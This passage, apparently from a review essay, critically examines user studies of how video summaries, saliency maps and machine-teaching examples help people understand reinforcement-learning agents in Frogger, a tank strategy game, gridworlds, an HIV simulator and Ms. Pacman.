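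The researchers labelled some results very correct or very incorrect, but these labels add no further evidence, because they say they chose the limits only to pick out results worth discussing. The limits also differ between questions, so a divergence of 0.73 counts as very incorrect for regions, but a distance of 0.73 on the level question does not.

The study also used only three agents, and the researchers had built flaws into two of them. Three agents are enough to show that a method can work for one agent and fail for another, but too few to show which methods suit which kinds of agent. Sequeira and Gervasio do suggest that agents with different abilities may need different combinations of methods. In their paper on the *IxDRL* toolkit, they describe the result in milder terms, saying that some dimensions convey an agent's competence better than others and that diversity helped users.

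### Viewers compared the agents better than they rated them

Viewers who rated all three agents too highly could still know which was best. The next table gives the divergences for the comparison between agents.

| Method | Level | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
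| Maxima–minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain–uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent–infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Most of these numbers are much lower than those for single agents. Certain, Maxima–minima, Frequent–infrequent and Sequence all scored 0.12 or less on both questions. The contrast is sharpest for Certain and Sequence, which both scored 0.91 for the high-vision agent's level. Their viewers greatly overrated that agent but still placed it roughly correctly among the three.

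In at least four of the 20 results in the table, viewers gave the highest rating to the wrong agent. We can tell because the divergence in those four is above 0.5. With three agents, 0.5 is the largest value possible when the right agent is rated highest, and it occurs when one set of proportions is split equally between agents A and B and the other equally between A and C.

The most extreme error is for Infrequent on the level question (0.92). Sequeira and Gervasio trace it mainly to the optimised and high-vision agents, so viewers must have rated the high-vision agent as the most capable, which makes sense if its rare moments show it out on the river. On the same question, Minima viewers seem to have ranked the fear-water agent first. Their clips showed that agent among the cars, while the other two were often back at the start.

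Minima and Frequent were the methods that misled viewers on the help question, where the fear-water agent should come first. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute both errors to the high-vision and fear-water agents, so viewers evidently thought the high-vision agent needed more help. The Frequent clips show the high-vision agent on the road with cars in view, but they also show the fear-water agent on the grass beyond the road, which could make it look as if the fear-water agent had got further.

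The conversion exaggerates differences, so each question mostly tests which agent viewers put first. For the level question that should be the best agent, and for the help question the worst. Frequent clips helped people spot the best agent but not the worst, so Frequent did very well on the level question and very badly on the help question, even though the same people watched the same videos. Infrequent clips did the reverse. A low score doesn't guarantee that viewers had all three agents in the right order.

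This result also explains why the Frogger study and the HIGHLIGHTS experiments don't contradict each other. Ms. Pacman viewers only had to pick the better of two agents, and Frogger viewers could often make that kind of comparison too, even after seeing only Certain clips. Sequeira and Gervasio's evidence against relying on one method is much stronger for absolute judgements, such as how far an agent will get, than for choosing between agents.

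Comparison has limits. The minima of the optimised and high-vision agents were nearly the same moments, an example of the look-alike summaries that *I Don't Think So* warns about. The side-by-side layout must also have made the agents easier to compare than if viewers had seen each one alone.

### Why every method scored 0.99 for the fear-water agent

The fear-water agent scored 0.99 on the level and help questions with every method, apart from a single 0.98. Taken at face value, this means that no summary gave viewers any idea of how bad the agent was. Sequeira and Gervasio argue that this happened because the agent does too little for any of their elements to capture distinct kinds of behaviour, and that a lack of variety in an agent's behaviour limits how informative a summary can be.

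Another possible explanation is the distance formula itself, because this agent's performance had no spread. A spread of exactly 0 would make the distance exactly 1 whatever the viewers said, so the published 0.99 suggests that the calculation used a tiny positive number instead. If that number was 0.0001 and the viewers' ratings had a spread of 0.25, the distance would be 0.99 even if their average rating was perfectly accurate.

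Viewers who were badly wrong would also score about 0.99. The distance would be 0.989 if their average were off by a quarter of the scale, and 0.995 if it were off by half. With these spreads, the measure does not distinguish accurate viewers from inaccurate ones.

The bell curves are to blame for this. Nishiyama (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance with Given Means*, proves that if two distributions have the same average, a difference in spread does not by itself force them apart. With suitable shapes, the distance can be as close to 0 as you like. Suppose the researchers had compared the five possible answers directly, and 60% of viewers had strongly agreed that the fear-water agent needs help. The correct answer is "strongly agree" in every game, so the distance would be

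$$\sqrt{1-\sqrt{0.6}} \approx 0.47$$

The same answers turned into a bell curve would give a distance close to 1.

Other results suggest that viewers understood more about this agent than the 0.99 implies. When Sequeira and Gervasio compared the agents with one another on the help question, seven of the ten methods scored 0.06 or less. The fear-water agent needs the most help, so viewers of those seven methods' summaries almost certainly noticed that it does. The sequence viewers' answers scored 0.02 on that comparison, even though the same answers gave the 0.99 on this agent's absolute rating.

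The argument about limited behaviour still has some support, since the choice of method had only a small effect on ratings of this agent. Some kinds of moment also occur only when behaviour varies, and the fear-water agent had too few maxima or minima to fill a four-clip summary without repeats.

But the choice of clips made a large difference to what viewers learned about where the agent goes. On the time question, the divergence ranged from 0.03 with Minima to 0.60 with Maxima.

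The practice question is harder to interpret. Summaries of the fear-water agent scored between 0.44 and 0.80, and seven of the ten methods scored below 0.55, which is what we would expect from viewers with no opinion if all the agent's deaths were in one region. Sequeira and Gervasio say the summaries made this agent seem to need practice equally everywhere, when its real difficulty is jumping onto logs. However, their ground truth counts the river as a wrong answer, because the agent never dies there. A high practice score for this agent could mean either that viewers had missed the flaw or that they had found it.

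## What happened when one summary showed every kind of moment

Each kind of clip misled viewers about at least one Frogger agent, and pairs of opposite kinds did better on average than single kinds. So one might expect Sequeira and Gervasio's All summary, with one clip of each of the six kinds, to do best.

Viewers were less confident after watching All than after any other summary, and they misjudged which agent could reach the highest level. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that combining many kinds of moment in one video can confuse people. Their data support this for comparing agents, but viewers of All judged single agents better than viewers of most other summaries did.

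### Viewers were less sure of their answers

Viewers' average confidence was lowest for All and highest for Sequence. A direct comparison of these two methods gave p = 0.00075, but the test across all eleven methods gave p = 0.047, above the 0.01 threshold.

The small p-value is weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned comparison, because eleven methods make 55 possible pairs and this pair differed most. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so 0.05 becomes 0.00091 and 0.01 becomes 0.00018. If 0.00075 is the uncorrected figure, it is significant at the 0.05 level after correction but not at the 0.01 level. Each person also saw only six of the eleven methods, so only about 21 of the 77 viewers would have rated both All and Sequence. The rest of the comparison is between different people, some of whom may be more confident in general than others.

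Viewers of All may have been less confident, but that doesn't mean they learned less. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the Ms. Pacman experiments, and the same seems true here. Averaging the same ten scores as before gives 0.32 for All and 0.38 for Sequence (lower is better), so the less confident viewers were slightly more accurate about single agents. Low confidence may even have been the right reaction to six clips that gave conflicting impressions. A single smooth crossing gives viewers less reason for doubt, but it led them to greatly overrate the high-vision agent.

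### All was never the best method or the worst

Sequeira and Gervasio report that viewers' perceptions of the agents were poor overall after watching All, but the scores for individual agents are more mixed. The table shows each score with its rank among the eleven methods. It omits ranks for the fear-water agent's level and help scores, which were close to 1 whichever summary viewers watched.

| Question | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
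|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.22 (9th) | 0.11 (2nd) | 0.18 (joint 5th) |
| Practice | 0.36 (10th) | 0.15 (4th) | 0.61 (joint 5th) |
| Level | 0.38 (6th) | 0.75 (7th) | 0.99 |
| Help | 0.09 (3rd) | 0.32 (7th) | 0.99 |

The time question was All's strongest. Its worst score there was 0.22, and only Certain–uncertain had a better worst score (0.18). Sequence and Frequent were far more accurate about the optimised agent, but their worst scores were 0.37 and 0.55. All was therefore a reasonable choice for someone who knew nothing about an agent and wanted to find out where it spends its time. Its average over the ten scores ranked fourth, behind Frequent–infrequent, Frequent and Certain–uncertain.

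The good help score for the optimised agent is weaker evidence, since undecided viewers would have scored well too.

All did much worse when viewers had to compare the agents. On the level question, its divergence was 0.52, the second worst after Infrequent (0.92). A value above 0.5 means that viewers put the wrong agent first. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the error to the high-vision agent, so viewers must have thought it could get further than the optimised agent. On the help question, All's divergence was 0.24, the third worst.

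The mistake about levels may have been small, because converting ratings to proportions exaggerates small differences. With τ = 0.05, a divergence of 0.52 would result if the high-vision agent's average rating were only about a fifth of a point higher than the optimised agent's on the five-point scale.

### Did viewers underrate the agents?

Sequeira and Gervasio offer two explanations for the poor results. One is that the variety of moments made it hard to judge an agent's overall ability. The other is that viewers underestimated how well the agent plays because half the clips showed rare situations or ones where it was uncertain.

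The second explanation relies on a miscount of the clips. Infrequent and uncertain states account for two of the six clips, or a third. The share is half only if we also count the minimum.

It also doesn't fit the scores. Suppose viewers' ratings had a spread of one point on the five-point scale and the levels reached covered a range of five. The high-vision agent's score of 0.75 would then mean an average rating of about 3.4, when the correct rating was 1.8. The error can't be a large underestimate, because 1.8 is already near the bottom of the scale. The optimised agent's score of 0.38 would mean a rating of either 3.2 or 4.5, when the correct one was 3.9. Since viewers put this agent below the high-vision agent, the rating must have been 3.2.

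On these assumptions, viewers underrated the better agent by more than half a point and overrated the weaker one by a point and a half. They rated both slightly above neutral, which supports the first explanation, because people might do this if they could hardly tell the two apart.

The clips of these two agents may have looked alike. Three of the six showed maxima, minima and certain states, which were much the same for both agents. The high-vision agent's infrequent clip probably didn't lower its rating either, since viewers who saw only its infrequent clips overrated it even more (0.96).

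The second explanation has another problem. Rare or difficult moments also made up half the clips in each of the three pairs, but when viewers compared the agents' levels, the pairs scored between 0.06 and 0.23, against 0.52 for All.

### Possible causes of the confusion

All differed from the pairs in several ways at once, and any of them could have confused viewers.

The summary that showed every kind of moment had only one example of each. Viewers who see two clips of rare situations can look for what they have in common, but with a single clip they may not know what it is meant to show.

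The clips had no labels. The instructions described the videos only as highlighting "different parts/moments of games", and the fading marked the key moment but not the reason for choosing it. This was true of every method, but it may matter more when a clip could have been chosen for any of six reasons instead of one or two.

Viewers also couldn't tell how common each moment was. A frequent state occurred at least 100 times as often as an infrequent one, yet each got five seconds. The optimised agent had 33 certain states and the fear-water agent had two, but All showed one for each agent. Showing a fixed number of each kind of moment can hide differences between agents. But Frequent–infrequent also gave common and rare moments equal time, and its viewers compared the agents well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

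All was also longer, so with three agents side by side, viewers had to keep track of 18 clips instead of 12. The choice of clips may have been unlucky too, since everyone who saw All apparently watched the same three videos.

An experiment could separate these causes, but it would need more than one new summary. The number of clips is the number of kinds multiplied by the number of examples of each, so it's impossible to change just one of the three. Five summaries would be enough:

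| Contents | Kinds | Examples of each | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent–infrequent, as tested | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Frequent–infrequent, longer | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| All, as tested | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Frequent–infrequent, longest | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| All, doubled | 6 | 2 | 12 |

If viewers did worse with six frequent and infrequent clips than with four, length would be part of the problem. If they did equally well with both lengths but worse with All, the cause would be either the variety of moments or the lack of repetition. The 12-clip summaries would help decide which. If viewers did as well with the doubled All as with the longest Frequent–infrequent, one example of each kind would have been too few. If they still did worse with the doubled All, the variety would probably be the cause.

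To test the other causes, researchers could show the same six All clips to three groups. One group would see no captions, another would see a caption naming the kind of moment, and the third would also see how often the agent meets that situation. They should use several sets of clips for each method, so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky choice.

### More explanation also overloaded people in a strategy game

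An earlier experiment tested whether people understand an agent better when they get two kinds of explanation at once. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one of them. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

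The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI or majored in computer science, followed the agent through 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted which object the tank would attack, then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. The second saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions. The third saw *reward bars*, which split each Q-value into its sources:

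$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $c$ stands for a type of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. If the agent expected 120 points from damaging enemies and −30 from damage to friends, the bars would show both numbers instead of only the total of 90. The fourth group saw both maps and bars.

At the end, everyone described how the agent makes its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005). The two explanations seemed to help with different things. Only eight people noticed that the agent was irrationally cautious about harming its friends, and all eight had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps.

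However, the combination sometimes made it harder to predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with no explanation were the most accurate. On one of them, a participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's own health, whether each object was a friend or an enemy, and the enemies' health, and got it wrong.

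Using both explanations was also more work than expected from the results for each one alone. Anderson and colleagues took the average time of the group with no explanation and added the extra time that participants needed with each explanation on its own. The group with both took longer than this total at every decision. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

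*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the researchers' longer account of the experiment, adds results from a standard survey of mental workload. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both explanations reported more time pressure than the sum of the separate effects would predict (p = 0.015).

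The comparison was flawed because the group with both explanations could see four rows of saliency maps, while the group with maps alone saw one. The first group's extra time and effort may have come partly from the additional maps, not just from combining the explanations. As with All, the summary with more kinds of information also had more information in total.

The experiment is only a parallel to the Frogger study, since it explained single decisions and used maps and bars instead of different kinds of clip. But it suggests that the same material can help people describe an agent in general and still hinder a specific judgement. Labels may also not be enough to prevent overload, since some participants found the maps and bars confusing even after a 20-minute tutorial on what they meant. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for the explanations they want. For a summary,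 this could mean starting with the frequent clips and letting viewers open the other kinds if they need them.

### Captions and performance figures

Sequeira and Gervasio propose two remedies. The first is to add short descriptions of what the clips show about the agent, so that viewers know, for example, when a clip shows a rare situation. The second is to add figures for the agent's overall performance. A viewer who knows that an agent usually plays well would then see a failure as a specific fault to fix, not as a sign that the agent is bad at everything.

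The Frogger study tested neither remedy, and in 2023 Sequeira and Gervasio were still developing user interfaces for their *IxDRL* toolkit. Admoni and colleagues' later experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because they compared written summaries with clips instead of adding captions to the clips.

The closest test of captions is in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), in which people played two games with simulated robots. In one, a person and a robot each had to collect a treasure from a maze, and each had to stand on a button to open a door for the other. Before playing, some people watched a video of a strategy for the maze. Others watched the same video with ten-second pauses at key moments, when a short text described what had happened. People who saw the captioned video finished their first game significantly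 faster than people who saw no video, while the plain video gave no significant improvement.

This is weak evidence for captions. The direct comparison between the two videos was not significant, and the groups had only 10 and 11 people. The pauses gave viewers more time to think, so they may have helped as much as the text. In the second game, where players only had to avoid bumping into one another, plain and captioned videos both helped. The captions also described the action ("H moves up to Upper button") but didn't explain why a moment had been selected, which is what viewers of All were missing.

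Performance figures would almost certainly have prevented the mistake about levels, because people who read that one agent reaches level 4.6 and another 2.0 would not say that the second gets further. But the figures would also reveal the answers to the questions about levels and help, so a fair test would need other questions, such as where each agent needs practice or what it would do in a new situation.

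Some evidence suggests that people without technical training use such figures sensibly. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people online to judge robots doing household tasks, such as moving a banana from a stove to a sink. Before each task, participants saw a still image and up to four pieces of information: success rates and descriptions of likely failures, for that task and for a similar one. Higher success rates made people trust the robot more. Each additional type of information also made them feel better informed, and success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures.

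So although extra information may have reduced people's confidence with All, it didn't here, perhaps because each item was a single labelled sentence. However, Sheidlower and colleagues measured how well informed people felt, not how correctly they judged the robot. Participants also saw the video of each task only after making their first judgements, so the study can't show whether a success rate helps people interpret a set of clips.

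## How viewers generalise from the examples they see

Even a clearly labelled summary shows only a few of the situations an agent can face, so viewers have to guess what it does in the rest. Lage and colleagues compared two ways of guessing. Some viewers might infer the agent's goal and then plan how to reach it. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it works back from behaviour to rewards. Others might recall a similar example and copy the action they saw there. This is *imitation learning*, which doesn't require knowing the agent's goal.

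HIGHLIGHTS and the Frogger methods choose clips without accounting for how viewers will generalise from them. *Machine teaching* starts with an assumption about how viewers reason. A program then searches for the examples that would let such viewers reconstruct the agent's policy most accurately.

### How the two assumptions lead to different examples

For example, an agent on a single row of nine tiles can move left, move right or stay. Its goal is to reach the blue tile and remain there.

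| Tile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | White | White | White | Green | Blue | Green | White | White | White |
| Action | Right | Right | Right | Right | Stay | Left | Left | Left | Left |

The summary can show the agent's action on two tiles, and viewers have to predict its actions on the other seven. They know that rewards depend only on colour.

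For viewers who infer goals, the program looks for actions that rule out wrong rewards. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then for every other action $a'$,

$$w^\top\left(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,a')}\right) \ge 0$$

Here $w$ lists the reward for each colour, and $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the time the agent would spend on each colour after taking action $a$ and then following its policy, with later steps weighted less. The condition means that the chosen action must earn at least as much as any alternative.

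On tile 4, the agent leaves green for blue. If it had waited one turn before leaving, it would have spent that turn on green instead of blue, so blue must be worth at least as much as green. On tile 3, the same comparison gives

$$(w_{\text{green}} - w_{\text{white}}) + \gamma\,(w_{\text{blue}} - w_{\text{green}}) \ge 0$$

which means that leaving white for the coloured tiles is worthwhile. The agent's actions on the other tiles add no new conditions. A two-step clip of tiles 3 and 4 is therefore enough for these viewers to conclude that the agent wants blue. They can also work out that it moves left from tile 9, although they never saw it on that side.

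Viewers who copy the nearest example need an example from each side, such as tiles 2 and 8. They then correctly predict what the agent does on every tile except the blue one, where the agent stays.

| Tiles shown | Correct predictions by viewers who infer the goal | Correct predictions by viewers who copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 2 and 8 | 7 of 7 if they guess blue, 4 of 7 if they guess green | 6 of 7 |

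Tiles 2 and 8 show that the agent heads for the middle, but not whether its goal is green or blue. Viewers who guess green will wrongly expect it to stop on tile 4 or 6.

Lage and colleagues chose examples for goal inference by adapting an algorithm from Brown and Niekum's (2018) *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It searches for the smallest set of demonstrations that covers all the conditions on the rewards. Lage and colleagues filled any remaining room in the summary with random runs of play.

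Their simulated copier is more elaborate than the one in the example. It gives each action $a$ a score in every unseen state $s$, which is an average of the scores in all other states, weighted by their similarity $v$:

$$f_a(s) = \frac{\sum_{s'} v(s,s')\,f_a(s')}{\sum_{s'} v(s,s')}$$

For each state in the summary, the action the agent took scores 1 and the others score 0. The program builds a summary for this copier by repeatedly adding the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions.

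The results depend on what counts as similar. In Lage and colleagues' gridworld, the copier compares the colours of a tile and its neighbours but ignores position, so it cannot distinguish tile 2 from tile 8, even though the agent moves in opposite directions on the two tiles.

### People infer goals only roughly

Earlier research on machine teaching assumed that viewers infer goals. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* tested this with a simulated car that balances safety against speed. A viewer who reasons perfectly could infer the car's rewards from one well-chosen example, because only the true rewards would produce exactly that path. The researchers also modelled less exact viewers, who might accept any rewards that lead to a similar-looking path.

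The researchers recruited 191 people, showed them examples of the car's driving and asked which of four paths it would take in each of six new situations. People did significantly better with examples chosen for the best of the inexact models than with the single example (p = 0.025). However, they picked that model after seeing the results of five, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The chosen examples were also not significantly better than eight random ones (p = 0.23).

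People generalised too far from a single manoeuvre. If they had seen the car merge behind another car but never in front of one, they tended to think it would always merge behind. They were then worse at predicting merges in front than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers added examples of the missing manoeuvres, the chosen examples did beat random ones (p = 0.049). The researchers suspected that people might partly be learning the behaviour directly instead of inferring a goal. Lage and colleagues later studied this possibility.

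### Simulated viewers usually did best with matching examples

Lage and colleagues ran simulations in three domains. The first was a 9 × 9 gridworld in which each of five colours had its own reward, from −100 to 100. The second was a small Pac-Man maze with one pellet and one ghost. The third was an HIV treatment simulator in which the agent uses six blood measurements to decide whether to give each of two drugs. One program chose the examples, and a simulated viewer used them to predict the agent's actions in other states.

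Predictions were usually most accurate when the examples suited the viewer's way of reasoning. The table shows accuracy on all unseen states for the four summaries that Lage and colleagues later tested on people.

| Examples chosen for | Gridworld: copier | Gridworld: goal inference | HIV: copier | HIV: goal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Goal inference | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

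In the gridworld, the wrong examples reduced accuracy to roughly 0.20, the level of random guessing. But Lage and colleagues picked these four summaries because they showed the benefit of matching, so the table is not a fair sample of possible summaries.

Two results did not fit the pattern. In Pac-Man, goal inference worked about as well with examples chosen for copying as with examples chosen for goal inference. In the HIV simulator, copiers who saw certain examples chosen for goal inference predicted many actions wrongly, yet the treatment policy they reconstructed worked about as well as the agent's own. This can happen when the wrongly predicted treatments are nearly as effective as the ones the agent would choose.

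Some summaries may suit both viewers who copy the agent and viewers who infer its goals. In earlier simulations, reported in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found no such summary for the gridworld. In Pac-Man, though, copiers made better use of examples chosen for goal inference when each example was two steps long instead of three or four. Someone who doesn't know how viewers will reason could look for a summary that works reasonably well for both kinds.

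### What 147 people did

Lage and colleagues used only the HIV simulator and the gridworld in their study with people, because they expected participants to have fewer preconceptions about these than about Pac-Man. They also disguised the names of the disease, drugs and blood measurements. Each of the 147 participants saw one summary in one domain, chosen either for copying or for goal inference. They then predicted the agent's action in nine new states, with a bonus based on how well they did, and explained in their own words how they had decided.

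In the HIV task, 78% of people described relying on similarity. One wrote that they "tried to match to a similar patient on the left". Only one person's answer suggested goal inference. Average accuracy was 0.45 with examples chosen for copying and 0.33 with examples chosen for goal inference (p < 0.001). Guessing would give 0.25.

This is good evidence that matching can help people, but the nine questions probably exaggerate the benefit. Simulated copiers given the wrong examples scored 13 percentage points lower across all unseen states (0.76 against 0.89), but 34 points lower on these nine (0.33 against 0.67). People's 12-point difference might be smaller in a more typical set of states.

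In the gridworld, 27% of people described inferring a goal and 15% described copying. The other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 0.38 for examples chosen for copying and 0.37 for the others. The 20 people who reported inferring a goal scored 0.66 on average, and the 11 who reported copying scored 0.27.

Inferring the agent's goal may have helped those 20 people, but they chose that strategy themselves, so they may just have been more attentive. Judging by the overall averages, people with vague answers also scored about 0.27. Anyone who had worked out the agent's goal would find it easier to write a clear explanation than someone who was mostly guessing.

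Even people who inferred goals did no better with the examples chosen for goal inference. Eight of the 20 had seen the examples chosen for copying, and most of those eight still realised that the agent was heading for blue. Similarly, in the nine-tile example, viewers who see tiles 2 and 8 get everything right if they guess that the agent is heading for blue. The simulated viewer may have been worse than people at making such guesses.

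People also used information that the simulations left out. Some thought the gridworld agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by colour. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts.

The difference between the two domains has several possible causes. Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy more when a domain is unfamiliar. Another possible cause is that planning an HIV treatment requires knowing how each drug changes the blood measurements, whereas anyone can see where an arrow on a grid leads. The displays may also have contributed, since the gridworld summary was a single map and the HIV summary was a page of separate charts.

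A later study of grid-based tasks found more goal inference. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how two simulated robots behave and asked some of them to explain their predictions. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs and only two mostly imitated earlier examples. Those 15 did best on most measures, though the other groups had at most four members each.

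In the Frogger study, the same kind of clip could work for one agent and fail for another. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that the best summary of the same agent also depends on the domain and the viewer. The evidence about individual viewers comes mainly from their simulations, because neither summary suited people better in the gridworld.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to video. Participants saw static arrows and bar charts, which they could consult while answering. People who watch clips have to remember what they saw, but movement might make a goal easier to recognise. The strategies are uncertain too, because one researcher classified them from short written answers, with another checking the classification, and people may not describe accurately how they made a decision.

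### Choosing examples for the individual viewer

If viewers differ, a program could estimate what each person believes and choose the next example accordingly. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a score for this in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). The score is the probability of an action under the agent's true rewards, divided by its average probability under the rewards the viewer considers possible. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 3. If the viewer already expected the action with probability 0.9, the score would be only 1, so the program favours examples that would surprise the viewer. They have tested this only in simulations.

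Lessons built from examples chosen for their surprise value can go too fast for real people. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) chose demonstrations by considering what viewers probably believed. This improved people's performance on difficult tests but worsened it on easy ones. They later suggested that the lessons had moved past the early ideas before people had learned them.

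Lee, Simmons and Admoni's next method, described in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), checks what viewers have learned along the way. In their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point per move and 3 for crossing mud. It first makes a two-move detour around some mud, which teaches viewers that it tries to avoid mud but may lead them to expect that it always will. In the next demonstration, a detour would take four extra moves, so the robot drives through the mud. Viewers then predict a route themselves. If they get it wrong, the program shows a demonstration aimed at that mistake and tests them again.

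Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and compared three versions of this teaching in two tasks. They measured how much less reward people's predicted routes earned than the robot's best route.

| Teaching method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed demonstrations | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, plus demonstrations and tests aimed at each person's mistakes | 0.24 |

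The loss was 43% lower with the full method than with fixed demonstrations, and most of the difference came from the harder task. But the middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The benefit may come largely from practice and correction, and it is unclear from this study how much the personalised demonstrations added. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups.

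Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, separated these effects better by quizzing both groups without revealing the correct answers. Their program uses a person's quiz answers to estimate which of several possible policies that person has in mind, then picks examples to correct that belief. Only half of the 30 students in their trial received examples chosen this way. Those students scored 86% on questions about a navigation robot's objectives, compared with 71% for the others. For a rescue robot, the scores were 88% and 77%.

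These results are promising, but the trial was small and the program was not very good at identifying what people believed. In a preliminary study, Qian and colleagues told 33 people how each robot behaves and tested whether the program could recover that description from their quiz answers. It found the exact policy for 12 people in the rescue task and only two in the navigation task, though it often chose a very similar one. Some of these errors arose because people got about half of the navigation questions wrong even after reading the description. The program can also identify only the beliefs its designers included, which covered 32 possible policies for navigation and 24 for rescue.

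## Agents with different goals, and clips with added explanations

The Ms. Pacman agents in the first HIGHLIGHTS experiments all had the same goal and differed only in how long they had trained. Clips that show differences in skill may not show what an agent is trying to do. Two later studies used agents with different goals and tested whether viewers learn more when each clip comes with an explanation of the agent's decision. These summaries kept the same moments and added information to them, unlike the Frogger summary that mixed six kinds of moment.

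### Three Pacman agents and a green overlay

Huber and colleagues trained three neural-network agents to play the Atari version of Ms. Pacman. The agents differed only in their rewards. The *Regular* agent earned the normal game points. The *Power pill* agent earned rewards only for eating power pills. The *Fear-ghosts* agent earned the normal points but received a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

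The study had 133 participants (134 in an early version of the paper) in four groups. Two groups saw five randomly drawn clips of each agent, and two saw five clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV using the best-minus-second-best formula. One group of each pair also saw *saliency maps*, the kind of highlighting used in Anderson and colleagues' tank game, as a green overlay on the video. Huber and colleagues made ten different sets of random clips so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusual draw.

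To make the overlay, a program starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing that number among the neurons that contributed to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1, a common version of the method gives the inputs those same shares. In most of the layers that process the image, Huber and colleagues' version gives all 10 to the largest contributor, so the final map highlights fewer places. In Pacman, the map mostly highlights the area around Pacman.

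Replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, changed the maps, so the maps do depend on what the agent learned. However, they depended too little on the last layers, where the network computes a separate value for each action. A map can therefore show where the agent's information comes from but reveals little about why the agent went left instead of right.

### Describing what an agent is trying to do

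Participants watched each agent's summary, described its strategy in writing and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. The choices were Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue (edible) ghosts and cherries. Later they saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf.

| Summary | Object score (maximum 7) | Correct choices between agents | Satisfaction when describing agents (1–5) |
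|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

People who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips had clearly higher object scores than people who watched random clips, both without maps (p = 0.008, effect size 0.34) and with them (p = 0.00003, effect size 0.58). The effect sizes are *rank-biserial correlations*, which run from −1 to 1. A value of 0.34 means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV viewer will have the higher score about 67% of the time, counting each tie as half.

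The scores were still low. Before the study, two of the researchers decided which objects were correct for each agent. For the Power pill agent, for example, participants gained a point for ticking Pacman and another for power pills, and lost a point for each other object they ticked. Pacman counted as correct for all three agents because they all relied on the area around it. Someone who ticked only Pacman every time would have scored 3, more than any group's average.

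Adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips made no difference to the object score (p = 0.514). Among viewers of random clips, those who saw maps scored half as much as those who didn't. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved scores (p = 0.965), but the same test for lower scores would have given p of about 0.035. The maps may therefore have lowered these viewers' scores, although this is one comparison among many.

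HIGHLIGHTS-DIV viewers averaged 2.13 points for their written descriptions with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088, effect size 0.195). Most of the gain came from people who noticed that the agent paid attention to its immediate surroundings. Noticing this earned a point for every agent, so the gain doesn't show that the maps helped people tell the agents apart. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV viewers more often recognised each agent's own goal, such as eating power pills or blue ghosts.

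### Choosing the better agent

People who saw random clips without maps chose the better agent 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips raised this to 70% (p = 0.014, effect size 0.30). When both groups had maps, the figures were 71% with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 65% with random clips, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.180, effect size 0.13).

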